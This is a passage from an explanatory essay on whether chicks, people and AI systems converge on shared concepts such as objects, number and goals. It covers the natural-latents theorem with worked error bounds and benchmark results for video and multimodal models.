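Another 21% of the agents preferred the wrong object, apparently because it looked more like the view they knew. The agents also differed from one another far more than the chicks did, although groups of them had the same design and were raised in the same conditions. The reward may be partly responsible, since it encouraged the agents to seek novelty, while the task required them to become attached to something familiar. Pak and colleagues suspect that the problem lay in the agents' memory and decision-making, since similar visual networks had learned to recognise the objects when they did not have to act.

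Artificial agents failed to separate an object from its background in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*. Chicks grew up with one object on one background and then saw it on new ones. All the chicks recognised the object, but none of the agents did, whichever learning program they used. The agents had learned the object and its background as a single pattern, so they lacked cohesion.

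A shared failure can be more informative than a shared success. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with line drawings of objects do not learn to recognise them. According to *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, transformers that learn from the order of pictures fail in the same way, while convolutional networks succeed. Nothing in the task requires this failure, just as nothing required rats and children to ignore a coloured wall, so it is good evidence that chicks and transformers learn about shape in similar ways. The two kinds of network had the same training goal and the same pictures but learned different things, so convergence depends on the learner as well as on the data.

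### The abilities still missing

The abstract of Justin Wood's talk *Radical Empiricism* lists the abilities that his laboratory's transformers have developed: sensitivity to edges, combining colour with shape, attention to shape, recognising objects from new angles, imprinting, collective behaviour and social preferences. In it, Wood argues that core knowledge comes from general learning and that inborn systems are unnecessary. But the list doesn't include object permanence, number or goal attribution, and no digital-twin study appears to have reproduced them. Several of the listed abilities help an animal recognise things in view or decide whom to join, while the core systems also represent latent variables such as a hidden object's position.

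The transformers lack object permanence partly because they are designed to process each picture separately. Once a chick's companion is hidden behind one of two screens, the picture looks the same whichever screen it is. A network without memory therefore can't tell which screen hides the companion, however well it recognises the companion in view. Training it to produce similar descriptions of frames 300 milliseconds apart wouldn't help with an object that is hidden for a minute. Large video models have a form of memory and are trained on far more visual input than a chick receives, so they are a separate test of what learning can achieve.

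The laboratory's latest position also allows evolution a larger role. In the talk *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence* (2026), Samantha Wood attributes newborn abilities to general-purpose networks coupled with structured bodies optimised for particular domains. If the body supplies part of the solution, through its eyes, its reflexes or its attachment to a companion, an AI system without such a body might not reach the same variables from the same data.

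An obvious next experiment is to train a network with memory only on the teleporting world. It would probably learn the swap, because the swap is regular and helps to predict what comes next. If so, it would differ from the chicks on the most basic of the core variables, even though both learned from the same scenes. The researchers could then train a second network on simulated retinal waves, slow its learning, and only then show it the teleporting object. If that network searched where the object vanished, as the chicks did, learning before hatching would become a serious explanation of object permanence. If it also learned the swap, the case for an inherited expectation or an inborn search reflex would be stronger.

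## When must two learners share a variable, and does agreement show that it lies in the world?

The chicks in the teleporting world ignored a swap that a network would probably learn, so two learners may see the same things and end up with different variables. But there are some variables whose information a learner must contain if it explains the data well enough. John Wentworth and David Lorell have proved a theorem about when this happens, and it is the main mathematical support for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The theorem doesn't directly cover chicks, fish and people, and even where learners do agree, the cause may lie in the learners rather than in the world.

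### Two conditions for a natural latent

*A visual guide to natural latents* introduces the idea with a field of tulips and sunflowers. The tulips are red and under a metre tall, and the sunflowers are yellow and mostly over a metre and a half. Height and colour are correlated across the whole field, but among the tulips alone, a flower's exact shade doesn't help predict its height. Species therefore accounts for the whole correlation. A natural latent must meet two conditions, and species meets both. The mediation condition requires the separate parts of the data to be independent given the latent variable, as height and colour are once the species is known. Species also meets the redundancy condition, because an observer can identify it from height alone or colour alone.

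Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same joint distribution, P(X₁, X₂), to two observables. Each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but the two latents may otherwise be quite different. According to their theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then work out Alice's.

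In the exact case, Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's if hers is natural and his mediates. Suppose Alice's latent is the species, and hold Bob's latent at any one value. Height and colour are then independent, because Bob's latent mediates between them. But the species can be read from either the height or the colour, and the two readings always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. So each value of Bob's latent goes with a single species, which means that the species is a function of Bob's latent.

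No weaker condition will do. Bob may use any latent that mediates, and X₁ itself does, because looking at X₁ a second time reveals nothing new about X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whichever one he uses, it must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. This makes it redundant, and since it mediates by assumption, it is a natural latent. Without the assumption that it mediates, Alice could call every plant "flower", which anyone could translate but which would explain nothing.

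The first half of the proof requires only that Alice's variable satisfy redundancy and Bob's satisfy mediation. So if an observer can read a variable from each of two parts of the data, every full explanation of how those parts are related must contain that variable.

The theorem guarantees that information about the species is present in Bob's memory, but not that he has a separate variable for it or acts on it. If he remembers every flower's exact height, his memory contains that information even if he has never divided the flowers into two kinds. Experiments with animals measure whether they act on information. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, but they offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

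### A shape behind a screen

Real observations are noisy, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let A be Alice's latent and B be Bob's. If B leaves ε_med bits of the dependence between X₁ and X₂ unexplained, and each observable alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about A, then the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B is

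H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Suppose an object is round or square with equal chance. X₁ is a view of it before it passes behind a screen, and X₂ is a view of it afterwards. Each view shows the right shape 99% of the time, and the errors in the two views are unrelated, so the views are independent given the shape. The redundancy error of the shape is then

ε_red = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

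If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the theorem implies that at most 0.16 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about the shape remain. When H bits of uncertainty remain about a choice between two options, the best guess is wrong at most H/2 of the time, which is 8% here. The table gives the corresponding figures for less reliable views.

| Each view shows the right shape | Redundancy error (bits) | Uncertainty the theorem allows (bits) | Most often that a guess from Bob's latent could be wrong |
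|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 8% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.57 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.94 | 47% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 1.44 | 50% |

When each view is right 80% of the time, the theorem allows more uncertainty than there was at the start, so it guarantees nothing. It guarantees something only when each view is right more than about 89% of the time. These are worst cases, and translation may work much better in practice. For example, if Bob's latent is the first view, a guess from it is right 80% of the time even in the bottom row.

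Poor views also matter less when there are many of them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that grouping observations usually gives much tighter bounds. If X₁ consists of 11 independent glances before the screen and X₂ of 11 glances after it, and each glance is right 80% of the time, the majority in each group is right nearly 99% of the time. This requires the shape to stay the same throughout.

Exact natural latents rarely exist. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026) shows this with a coin toss that two people observe. If both see it perfectly, they share one bit, and each can write down a result that is certain to match the other's. If the second person's observation is a random guess just 1% of the time, they still share about 0.955 bits, but they can't write down anything informative about the toss that is certain to match. An exact natural latent would require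 that certainty, so none exists in this case.

A follow-up, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026), calculates how small the errors can get when two people watch one room through cameras in opposite corners, assuming that what they see varies continuously and follows a bell curve. Any variable that fully explains the agreement between the two feeds then contains some information that an observer can't work out from one feed alone. This remainder rises to half a bit as the feeds become nearly identical, and disappears only if they match perfectly. The post concludes that observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept.

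That conclusion is less serious than it sounds. Half a bit corresponds to halving the variance, so if the concept is an object's position, one observer's estimate is about 1.4 times as spread out as the estimate the two could make together. Hardly anyone would say that the two observers had different concepts of where the object was. For categories such as round and square, the remainder even shrinks to zero as the views improve.

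### Do objects, numbers and goals meet the conditions?

Persisting objects come closest to a case where two learners must share a variable. An object usually keeps its shape, colour and size behind a screen, while its angle and the light on it change. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, in which part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over some period and the rest changes so much that its starting state no longer helps predict its final state. The part that stays the same is approximately a natural latent between the beginning and the end of the period.

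However, that latent also includes everything else that lasts. Suppose the lamp in the room is equally likely to be bright or dim, and both views show which. The shape alone then leaves one bit of the agreement between the views unexplained, so the natural latent is the shape and the lamp's brightness together. Bob's explanation must still contain the shape, because the shape is redundant, but he need not separate it from the brightness. The artificial agents that learned an object and its background as a single pattern could pass the theorem's test and still have no variable for the object.

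The position of a hidden object is a harder case. If a train moves steadily through a tunnel, an observer can work out its position from its entry or its exit, so the position is redundant. But if an experimenter secretly tips food from one cup into another, an observer can't work out where the food ends up from what they saw beforehand. The theorem then gives no reason for different learners to share a variable for the food's position, even though great apes seem to have one.

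A mind needs many latents at once, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers this case. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), Wentworth and Lorell's result on the agreement of two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. In a perfect condensation, an observer can recover each latent from any single observation that the latent affects. Two learners with perfect condensations of the same data therefore agree on each latent taken together with the broader latents above it.

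Ordinary scenes may not meet the conditions for the strongest results. *Research directions in condensation* considers a learner with one variable for the rough shape of a tree and another for the shape of a branch. The strongest results require that an observer can recover the tree's shape without looking at the branch. That is plausible for a twig on an oak but not for one of the two main limbs of a forked tree. Without a clear gap between scales, two learners' variables may match only loosely, so that a few of one learner's variables together determine each of the other's. The two learners could then divide a scene into different objects and both predict it well.

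For number, the answer depends on what counts as an observable. Two glimpses of the same nine balls, before and after someone stirs them, both contain the exact number, so it is fully redundant for any learner that can count. Yet the Pirahã don't seem to track exact numbers of this size. The observables could instead be the rough impressions that a glimpse leaves. With the Mundurucu's Weber fraction of 0.17 and a logarithmic scale, one glimpse distinguishes 4 from 12 about 99.9% of the time, and the theorem allows less than 0.02 bits of uncertainty. But one glimpse distinguishes 8 from 12 only about 88% of the time, and the theorem then allows slightly more than one bit, which is too much to guarantee anything.

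Total area passes just as easily, because stirring the balls doesn't change their size. The theorem therefore can't explain why a learner would represent number instead of amount. It also doesn't show that the "three" in three balls is the same variable as the "three" in three apples. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* raises this question about the redness of a marker and the redness of a car. It proves that if a latent is robustly natural over a mixture, it is also natural over each part. A learner whose number variable worked for a mixture of balls and apples could therefore use it for either alone, but a learner with a separate variable for each might never connect the two.

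A goal links what an agent does on one occasion to what it does on another. In Woodward's test, the person's goal links her reaches before and after the toys swap places. An observer can tell whether she wants the toy or just favours that side of the table only after the swap. Even then, a single action may be a poor guide. If an observer needs to see 11 actions to be sure that an animal is looking for food, and the animal stops being hungry after five, the observer can't be sure of the goal. Goals are therefore the least likely of the three to meet the conditions, except where an agent pursues one goal for a long time in changing surroundings.

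In all these cases, a variable stands out only when other things change around it. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* proves a related result, that a learner can recover hidden concepts without assuming what kind they are if there is enough diversity across classes of observations. The chicks that responded to number after growing up with varied shapes may be an example. *A visual guide to natural latents* notes that a latent is natural only relative to a dataset. For example, painting all the tulips blue would change the best model of the field.

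### Chicks, fish and people make different predictions

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree completely about how likely every combination of X₁ and X₂ is. A chick, a fish and a person have different eyes, live in different places and expect different things to happen next, so they don't agree in this way. If the searches of the chicks in the teleporting world reflect what they expected, the chicks were wrong about where the object would reappear, and the theorem has no bearing on what they shared with a learner that got it right.

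Two learners can make nearly the same predictions and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows this with a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a million billion. By the usual measure of difference between predictions, the agents are only about 50 bits apart. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty, because in its view the input and output have no relationship to explain.

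The example is contrived, because the two agents expect completely different things whenever they use the channel. Fifty bits is a small difference only compared with a million. Learners that have seen similar things would rarely disagree in this way, so in practice near-agreement may still be good evidence of shared variables, though it doesn't prove that they exist.

The theorem can also apply to small parts of the world, because Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Suppose X₁ is the side where a companion disappears and X₂ is the side where it comes back. In an ordinary farmyard, a chick and a person might well make the same predictions about these. If the chick's model fully explained the link between X₁ and X₂, it would have to contain whatever a person could read from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. But that might be a single bit, left or right, which is much less than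 a shared concept of an object. The experimenter would also first have to show that the chick predicts as well as the person does.

### Could shared pressures explain the agreement?

According to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, learners often converge because they share data, pressures and limits. If so, agreement between similar learners doesn't show that a very different learner would find the same concept.

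The strongest of these pressures is the need to save memory. A full physical description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are enough for most purposes. Arithmetic saves memory too, since a learner that knows 3 + 2 = 5 needs no separate facts for sheep and coins. Almost every learner has limited memory, so the convergent abstraction hypothesis also predicts that objects and arithmetic will be very widespread, and that even aliens would have them.

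Other concepts depend on more specific conditions. Aliens of roughly our size, in surroundings like ours, would probably also have concepts of containers, tools and agents, but they would need to study people to form concepts of chairs, money or promises. A learner that relied on smell or sonar might divide up the world differently from one that relied on sight. The two hypotheses therefore make nearly the same prediction about objects, but their predictions differ more for agents and most for moral concepts.

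A learner's design can strongly affect which categories it learns. Faint noise fooled some image classifiers into labelling an apple a toaster. Researchers trained others on several resolutions of each picture and required the answers to agree across resolutions. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. Both kinds of classifier learned from photographs, but only those required to agree across resolutions came close to human categories.

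Pressures and the world need not be rival explanations. Wings evolved several times because the physics of air leaves few ways to fly, so their repeated evolution is evidence about air. That evidence is limited, because nobody can tell from a list of winged animals how many other ways of flying there are, or whether all the animals on the list started with limbs that could become wings. Even if crows and monkeys evolved number neurons separately, their agreement would leave the same two questions open about number.

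### Do the variables depend on the observer?

Some critics argue that whenever two learners share concepts, the explanation lies almost entirely in the learners. The learners need similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, and changing any one of these can lead them to different concepts. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, however long it looks at the sky.

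The critics illustrate how goals affect concepts with a game on a grid of 36 squares, each randomly black or white at the start. One player scores for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the outer rim white and the middle black. If their memory is limited, the first will come to use "top half" and "bottom half" as concepts, and the second "rim" and "middle", even though both see the same grid with the same kind of eye. With unlimited memory, neither would need any concepts, because each could store a separate instruction for every square.

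This is a weaker counterexample than it seems. The squares are random, so no part of the grid carries information about any other part, and a natural latent has nothing to explain. The game shows that goals can create categories where the world has none, but not that a learner would ignore a category that does exist in the world, such as the species in the field of flowers.

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis have several other replies. If both players used the same grid, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves. Deafblind people use touch to acquire much the same concepts as everyone else. And a learner that doesn't know in advance what it will need has a reason to track whatever is widely useful, and to build instruments for what it can't sense. These replies work best for capable, general learners. They give much less reason to expect a guppy to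 share our concepts, so it would be more impressive if guppies did, and their failure to do so would count for little against the hypothesis.

Another reply is that natural abstractions form a discrete set. A bee and a person may use different members, but neither should use a concept slightly different from a natural one. This makes the hypothesis easier to test, because it predicts gaps between natural abstractions. It also makes the hypothesis less reassuring, since two learners could each use only natural abstractions and still have few in common. The Ngöbe adults and American students may be an example, if "responds to its surroundings" and "is conscious" are separate natural abstractions close to "agent".

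### Agreement at a human scale

Photographs, films and written descriptions mostly cover things between a few millimetres and a few kilometres across, because those are the things people care about. Learners that agree after training on such material may have converged on the structure of the human-scale world rather than that of the world in general. The animals in these experiments extend the range only a little. A zebrafish larva is a few millimetres long and a horse is a couple of metres long, but both live among solid things that hold together and block one another's way.

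Physics gives some reason to doubt that concepts carry over between scales. The ray theory of light works well for grinding a lens, but it predicts infinite brightness where light comes to a focus. Explaining the fine bright and dark fringes found there takes ideas from both the ray and the wave theories. Even in Wentworth's favourite example, a box of gas, the usual calculation of entropy depends on how finely a physicist chooses to divide up the gas's possible states, and the motions of the molecules don't determine that choice.

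Defenders reply that observers can't freely choose how to summarize a gas. Collisions soon make any finite-precision measurement of individual molecules useless for prediction, leaving only pressure, temperature and volume. Even someone who cared only about where one particular molecule would be a minute later could do no better with any other summary. This is a good answer for observers who measure with ordinary precision. But the limit on precision depends partly on the observer, so the reply supports only the claim that the world fixes the best summary for each kind of observer. It leaves open whether that summary is the same for all observers.

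For many purposes, human-scale agreement would be enough. If an AI system works in offices and kitchens, it matters little in practice whether a learner the size of a bacterium would share its concept of a cup. The critics accept that systems trained on human-scale data may keep arriving at human-scale concepts. But they dispute that this is guaranteed, since developers could later train systems on other data, such as simulations of molecules.

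### What would separate the two readings?

A useful test would keep the events the same and change the learner as much as possible. Finding more vertebrates that track objects would not distinguish between the two hypotheses, because both predict that result.

Researchers could begin without any learner. They could record a room with cameras, microphones and sonar, then measure how well each recording alone reveals the shapes, numbers and goals of the things in it. A variable that can be recovered from every recording is redundant across very different senses, so by the theorem, any model that fully explains how the recordings are related must contain it. That would be evidence about the world that doesn't depend on what chicks and people have in common.

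The next step would be to train learners with different senses, designs and goals, and see which variables they use. If all those that predict well have a separate variable for each object, including learners that never received a picture, that would strongly support the natural abstraction hypothesis. If some predict equally well with other variables, that would strongly support the convergent abstraction hypothesis instead. The theorem would then help explain why a learner lacked a variable that others had. The variable might not have been redundant in that learner's data, the learner might have left part of the data unexplained, or it might contain the information without using it as a variable.

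Researchers can also look for inputs that two learners classify differently. If the learners have found the same feature of the world, an input that one treats as an extreme example should also be an example to the other. The apple that a classifier took for a toaster fails this test, and so does the black dot that zebrafish followed because it moved in short bursts. A person and a young zebrafish would agree about nearly every fish in a stream, but no person would take the dot for a fish. For agents, then, there is already some evidence of agreement that holds only in familiar surroundings. Few experiments have looked for such inputs for objects or number, though the experiment with chicks in the teleporting world is a start.

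## Do AI systems find objects, number and agents?

The networks trained in copies of the chicks' chambers are small and learn from little data. But the fourth premise of the argument from animal minds covers AI systems in general, and the largest learn from far more video, pictures and text than any animal sees. Researchers have tested these large systems with methods from infant studies. Some video models hold information about hidden objects but fail to use it. Multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, can count but sometimes make mistakes. There is little good evidence yet about goals.

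A system can fail one of these tests because it never learned the variable, or because it learned the variable but didn't use it. It can also pass by using a different variable that matches ours on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones. The fourth premise is only that AI systems will learn the same variables as we do, so an unused variable is compatible with it, but a missing or merely similar one counts against it.

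### Measuring surprise in a video model

Researchers measure a video model's prediction error when it is shown an impossible event, since they can't measure how long it looks. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to V-JEPA, a model that Meta trained by masking parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA's encoder turns a clip into lists of numbers called representations, and its predictor estimates the representation of a masked part from the rest of the clip. Because the model doesn't have to predict individual pixels, its representations can leave out details such as the exact flutter of leaves.

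In the test, the model receives some frames of a clip and predicts the representations of the frames that follow. Its surprise at time t is

surprise(t) = ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖

where ẑₜ is the predicted representation, zₜ is the one the encoder produces when the frames arrive, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The clips come in pairs that differ in one event. In one clip, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out, and in the other it never comes out. The model is right if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

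V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-rendered scenes. It scored 66% on a second benchmark, GRASP, and 62% on a third, InfLevel. Two multimodal language models and a model that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks.

Object permanence was one of V-JEPA's strengths. A smaller version of the model scored 86% on the permanence clips in IntPhys, compared with 51% for untrained networks. It also beat untrained networks on permanence in GRASP and InfLevel, but showed no reliable gain over them on solidity or collisions. Training on 128 hours of video was enough for better-than-chance scores on IntPhys.

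Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge does not have to be built in. For objects, their result is some of the best evidence for the fourth premise, because nobody labelled the objects in the videos or told the model that they persist. The researchers chose whichever number of context frames gave the best score for each property, which inflates the model's scores a little. But they did the same for the untrained networks, which still scored close to 50% on IntPhys, so this choice can't explain much of the gap between the trained and untrained networks on that test.

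### A harder benchmark

The success did not carry over to IntPhys 2, a 2025 benchmark with more realistic scenes, changing shadows and sometimes a moving camera. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), it covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability, the principle that objects don't change their features for no reason. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, December 2025) reported the scores of four video models on it.

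| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours of varied video | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same head-camera footage | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 0.54 |

People scored 96% in an earlier study. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 10,000 times as much video as the last model in the table, which Garrido and colleagues trained, but did no better. Su and colleagues also found that the models' surprise rose and fell similarly during the possible and impossible clips of a pair, so a little noise could decide which clip had the higher average surprise.

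Su and colleagues hoped that a model would learn more from the kind of video an infant sees, but it didn't. This was not a very fair test of the idea. The recordings begin when the children are six months old, and infants already expect hidden objects to persist at five months. A child can also connect the movements of its head and hands with what it sees, whereas the model received only the pictures.

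### Information the predictor doesn't use

A model with a low score may have no variable for a hidden object, or it may have one that its predictions ignore. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, found a way to distinguish these cases in V-JEPA 2. They rendered two versions of films of a moving ball, identical up to a certain moment, after which the ball either keeps going or vanishes. They cut out the strip of the picture where the ball would be from that moment on, let the predictor fill it in, and checked which version the prediction was closer to.

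In the most closely examined version of the model, the prediction was closer to the film with the ball in 92% of scenes just after the ball was out of sight. About a quarter of a second later, this had fallen to zero. The prediction still contained a faint trace of the ball, but too weak to make it closer to the film with the ball. When the ball had stopped moving before it disappeared, the prediction was closer to the film with the ball in 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible frame would have scored 97 to 98%.

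Yet the encoder's output still contained the information. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from that output whether the ball was there. For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over the ball, the probe detected it with at least 91% accuracy. When the researchers applied the same probe to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. So V-JEPA 2's encoder output contained information about the ball that its predictor barely used. This isn't quite memory, because the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames from before the box closed.

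A coin in a real hand gave a different result. Once the hand had closed, a probe on the encoder's output detected whether a coin was there with only 56 to 59% accuracy. The encoder itself had lost most of the information, so the predictor had little to use.

The predictor was easy to fix. After 3,000 steps of extra training on films of a ball entering a box, it predicted a ball in the opened box in every test scene where one had gone in, and almost never when the box had been empty from the start. The test films came from the same program as the training films, but the predictor also scored 85 to 97% when the background was natural video. The extra training may have overcorrected it. For more than a second after a moving ball went out of sight, its predictions mostly still included the ball, even when the end of the film showed that the ball was gone.

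The same extra training raised the model's score on the original IntPhys benchmark, but this does not necessarily show that the model had learned object permanence. Xie and Alanwar also trained the predictor on films that teach something other than object permanence.

| Extra training | IntPhys score |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Balls hidden in boxes | 93.3% |
| Moving objects, no boxes | 93.9 to 94.7% |
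| Objects that never move | 93.8% |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 88.7% |

Even films in which objects do not persist from one frame to the next raised the score. The order of the last three rows changed when the researchers used another scoring rule. In another experiment, they also trained the encoder, using clips of real hands. The model then distinguished a hand that still held a coin from one that had held it earlier, though the test had only a dozen or so clips. But its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below guessing. A high IntPhys score, including V-JEPA's 98%, is therefore weak evidence of object permanence.

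Some of the models' errors resemble the last-place rule, the habit of searching where an object was last seen. Xie and Alanwar trained one predictor on natural video with part of the picture hidden from some moment until the end of the clip. For most of the two seconds after a moving ball disappeared, its predictions were usually closest to a film in which the ball had stopped where it was last visible. Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that predicts video piece by piece, gave a similar result with boxes. After about two seconds, it predicted that the ball was in the box in 87% of scenes where the box had stayed put, but in only 23% of scenes where the box had moved. Similarly, horses could find food in a bucket that stayed still but lost track of it when the buckets swapped places.

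Multimodal models may have a similar gap between perceiving and predicting. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict what would happen when objects collided, slid or fell. Counting only the questions where a model had perceived the starting scene correctly changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +4.0 percentage points for four models. Perceiving the scene correctly apparently helped little in predicting what came next, although the change would also be small if the models had perceived nearly every scene correctly.

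### Models that generate video

Video generators have a harder task, because they must draw what comes out from behind the screen. They often get it wrong even when their internal activity distinguishes possible events from impossible ones. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied three generators that turn random noise into video step by step. The researchers ran this process backwards from existing clips to estimate the internal activity that would have produced each one.

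A probe on that activity classified single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel with up to 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for one version of V-JEPA 2. A probe on the compressed video that the generators receive as input did no better than guessing, so the generators must compute the difference themselves. They could do this without representing objects, because a generator trained on ordinary video might respond differently to anything unusual, such as an abrupt change in part of the picture.

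Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, tested video generators on object permanence and solidity. They wrote WROP, a collection of 150 small programs that render scenes such as balls rolling through tunnels, shuffled cups, and plates sliding out from under balls. They gave fourteen generators the first half of a clip and a written description, and each had to produce the second half. Twenty people then compared pairs of results without knowing which generator had made them.

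In the scenes that the researchers examined closely, the most common failure was letting a ball roll through a hole half its width. Several generators made this mistake, including the two rated highest overall. The five-day-old chicks that avoided a screen too narrow to hide their companion had to make a similar judgement of size. In another scene, a ball sits under the front cup on a turntable, which then makes half a turn. A generator called Seedance 2.5 drew the turn correctly but revealed the ball under the cup now in front, where an animal using the last-place rule would expect it.

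Zhang and colleagues also took an existing model from NVIDIA and trained it on 1.5 million WROP clips. It came third of the 14, and first among the four that continue a clip from its last frame. The ratings work like those in chess, where the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The trained model had a rating of 1,680 and the next-best continuation model had 1,457, so people would prefer the trained model about 78% of the time, even though its videos had a much lower resolution than the others. Its rank ranged from first, on scenes in which a screen passes in front of still objects, to eighth, on collisions.

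The experiment can't show how much of this came from the training, because the researchers did not test the same model without it. The test scenes also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the model may have learned these kinds of scene without learning a general principle. The people judged how natural the motion looked and how well it matched the description, as well as whether objects persisted, so they could have preferred a video that was physically wrong.

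### Counting

Early image-recognition networks contained units that responded most strongly to particular numbers of dots, much like the number neurons in crows. But a network with such units can't necessarily count the objects in a photograph. When asked how many objects a photograph contains, current multimodal models usually answer correctly.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right repeatedly and on closely related versions of a question. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, which includes counting objects. More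 time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

These figures exaggerate how often the models fail in general, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Their choice of questions may also affect the share of errors that involve vision. Still, *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in a test of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer, some of them about counting.

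Asking for the exact number of mugs is in one way a stronger test than asking which of two groups is larger. An animal can choose the larger group by comparing areas, but area alone isn't enough to work out that there are four mugs when the mugs could be any size. A model could still rely on other features without this being obvious. Gao and colleagues found that models tended to judge blue objects as moving faster than green ones. A model that confuses colour with speed might also confuse number with density or spread, so the controls from the animal experiments are just as useful for testing models.

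Video generators do worse at keeping number constant. In one WROP scene, a ball rolls into a rack of six others. The generator Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 drew at least 12 balls before the collision instead of seven, and then made one disappear. In its version of a simpler scene, three balls entered a tunnel and four came out. Chicks kept track more accurately when they watched objects move between two screens.

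Even perfect counting by a multimodal model would be weak evidence that AI systems discover number independently, because the model learns number words and counting from human text. The Tsimane' results suggest that people also depend on these tools for exact numbers above three or four. So when a model and a person both count seven objects correctly, both most likely learned to count from people. Approximate number would be a better test. If a network trained without text made errors that depended on the ratio between the numbers of items in two groups, regardless of the groups' area and density, it would share a trait with fish and chicks that it could not have copied from human writing.

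### What people want and what they see

The evidence about agents comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests 12 abilities with 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, and later versions include models up to early 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four abilities. "Intentionality" means recognising what others want, and "perspective" means recognising what they can see.

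| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 | 74 |
| Continuity | 79 | 63 | 64 | 61 |
| Intentionality | 82 | 85 | 88 | 35 |
| Perspective | 92 | 43 | 55 | 74 |

GPT-4o and o1, two models from OpenAI, did slightly better than people at recognising what someone wants but much worse at recognising what someone can see. InternVL3-78B, an open-weight model, had the opposite pattern. If each model had one general variable for agents, we would expect the two abilities to correlate more closely. Larger models also tended to do worse at recognising what someone can see, though they improved at many other things.

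These scores come from models that are now well out of date. The near-perfect results that Kelly and colleagues report cover a few questions about physical common sense, so current models would probably do better at object permanence than GPT-4o did. It is harder to tell how much they have improved on goals and perspectives.

The models may have scored highly on intentionality without attributing goals as infants do. A model given a picture of a person reaching towards a kettle can answer that she wants tea because its training data includes a lot of text about kettles. General knowledge doesn't help in Woodward's test, where two objects swap places and the infant has to learn from the earlier reaches which one this person wants. An AI version could show someone repeatedly choosing an unlikely object, such as an empty jar next to a full one, and then swap the jars.

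Li and colleagues also tried different ways of asking the questions. Most made no difference, but adding a short explanation of the concept raised accuracy by more than 6%. They suggest that the explanation helps a model retrieve knowledge it has but would not otherwise use. That could be right, but telling a model that objects continue to exist when hidden also nearly gives away the answer to a question about permanence.

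### Agreement on ordinary pictures only

To test whether models had the concepts or had learned shortcuts, Li and colleagues changed the pictures in 45 of their questions so that the right answer was reversed. One original question shows a bridge that looks narrower in the distance, though people know its width stays the same. To reverse the answer, the altered picture has to show a bridge that does get narrower, so a model can't succeed by repeating what is usually true of bridges.

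People did about equally well on both versions, but almost none of the models did. Some, including GPT-4o, scored well on the ordinary pictures and below chance on the altered ones. This suggests that they had often learned which answer goes with which kind of scene, rather than how to distinguish how wide something is from how wide it looks.

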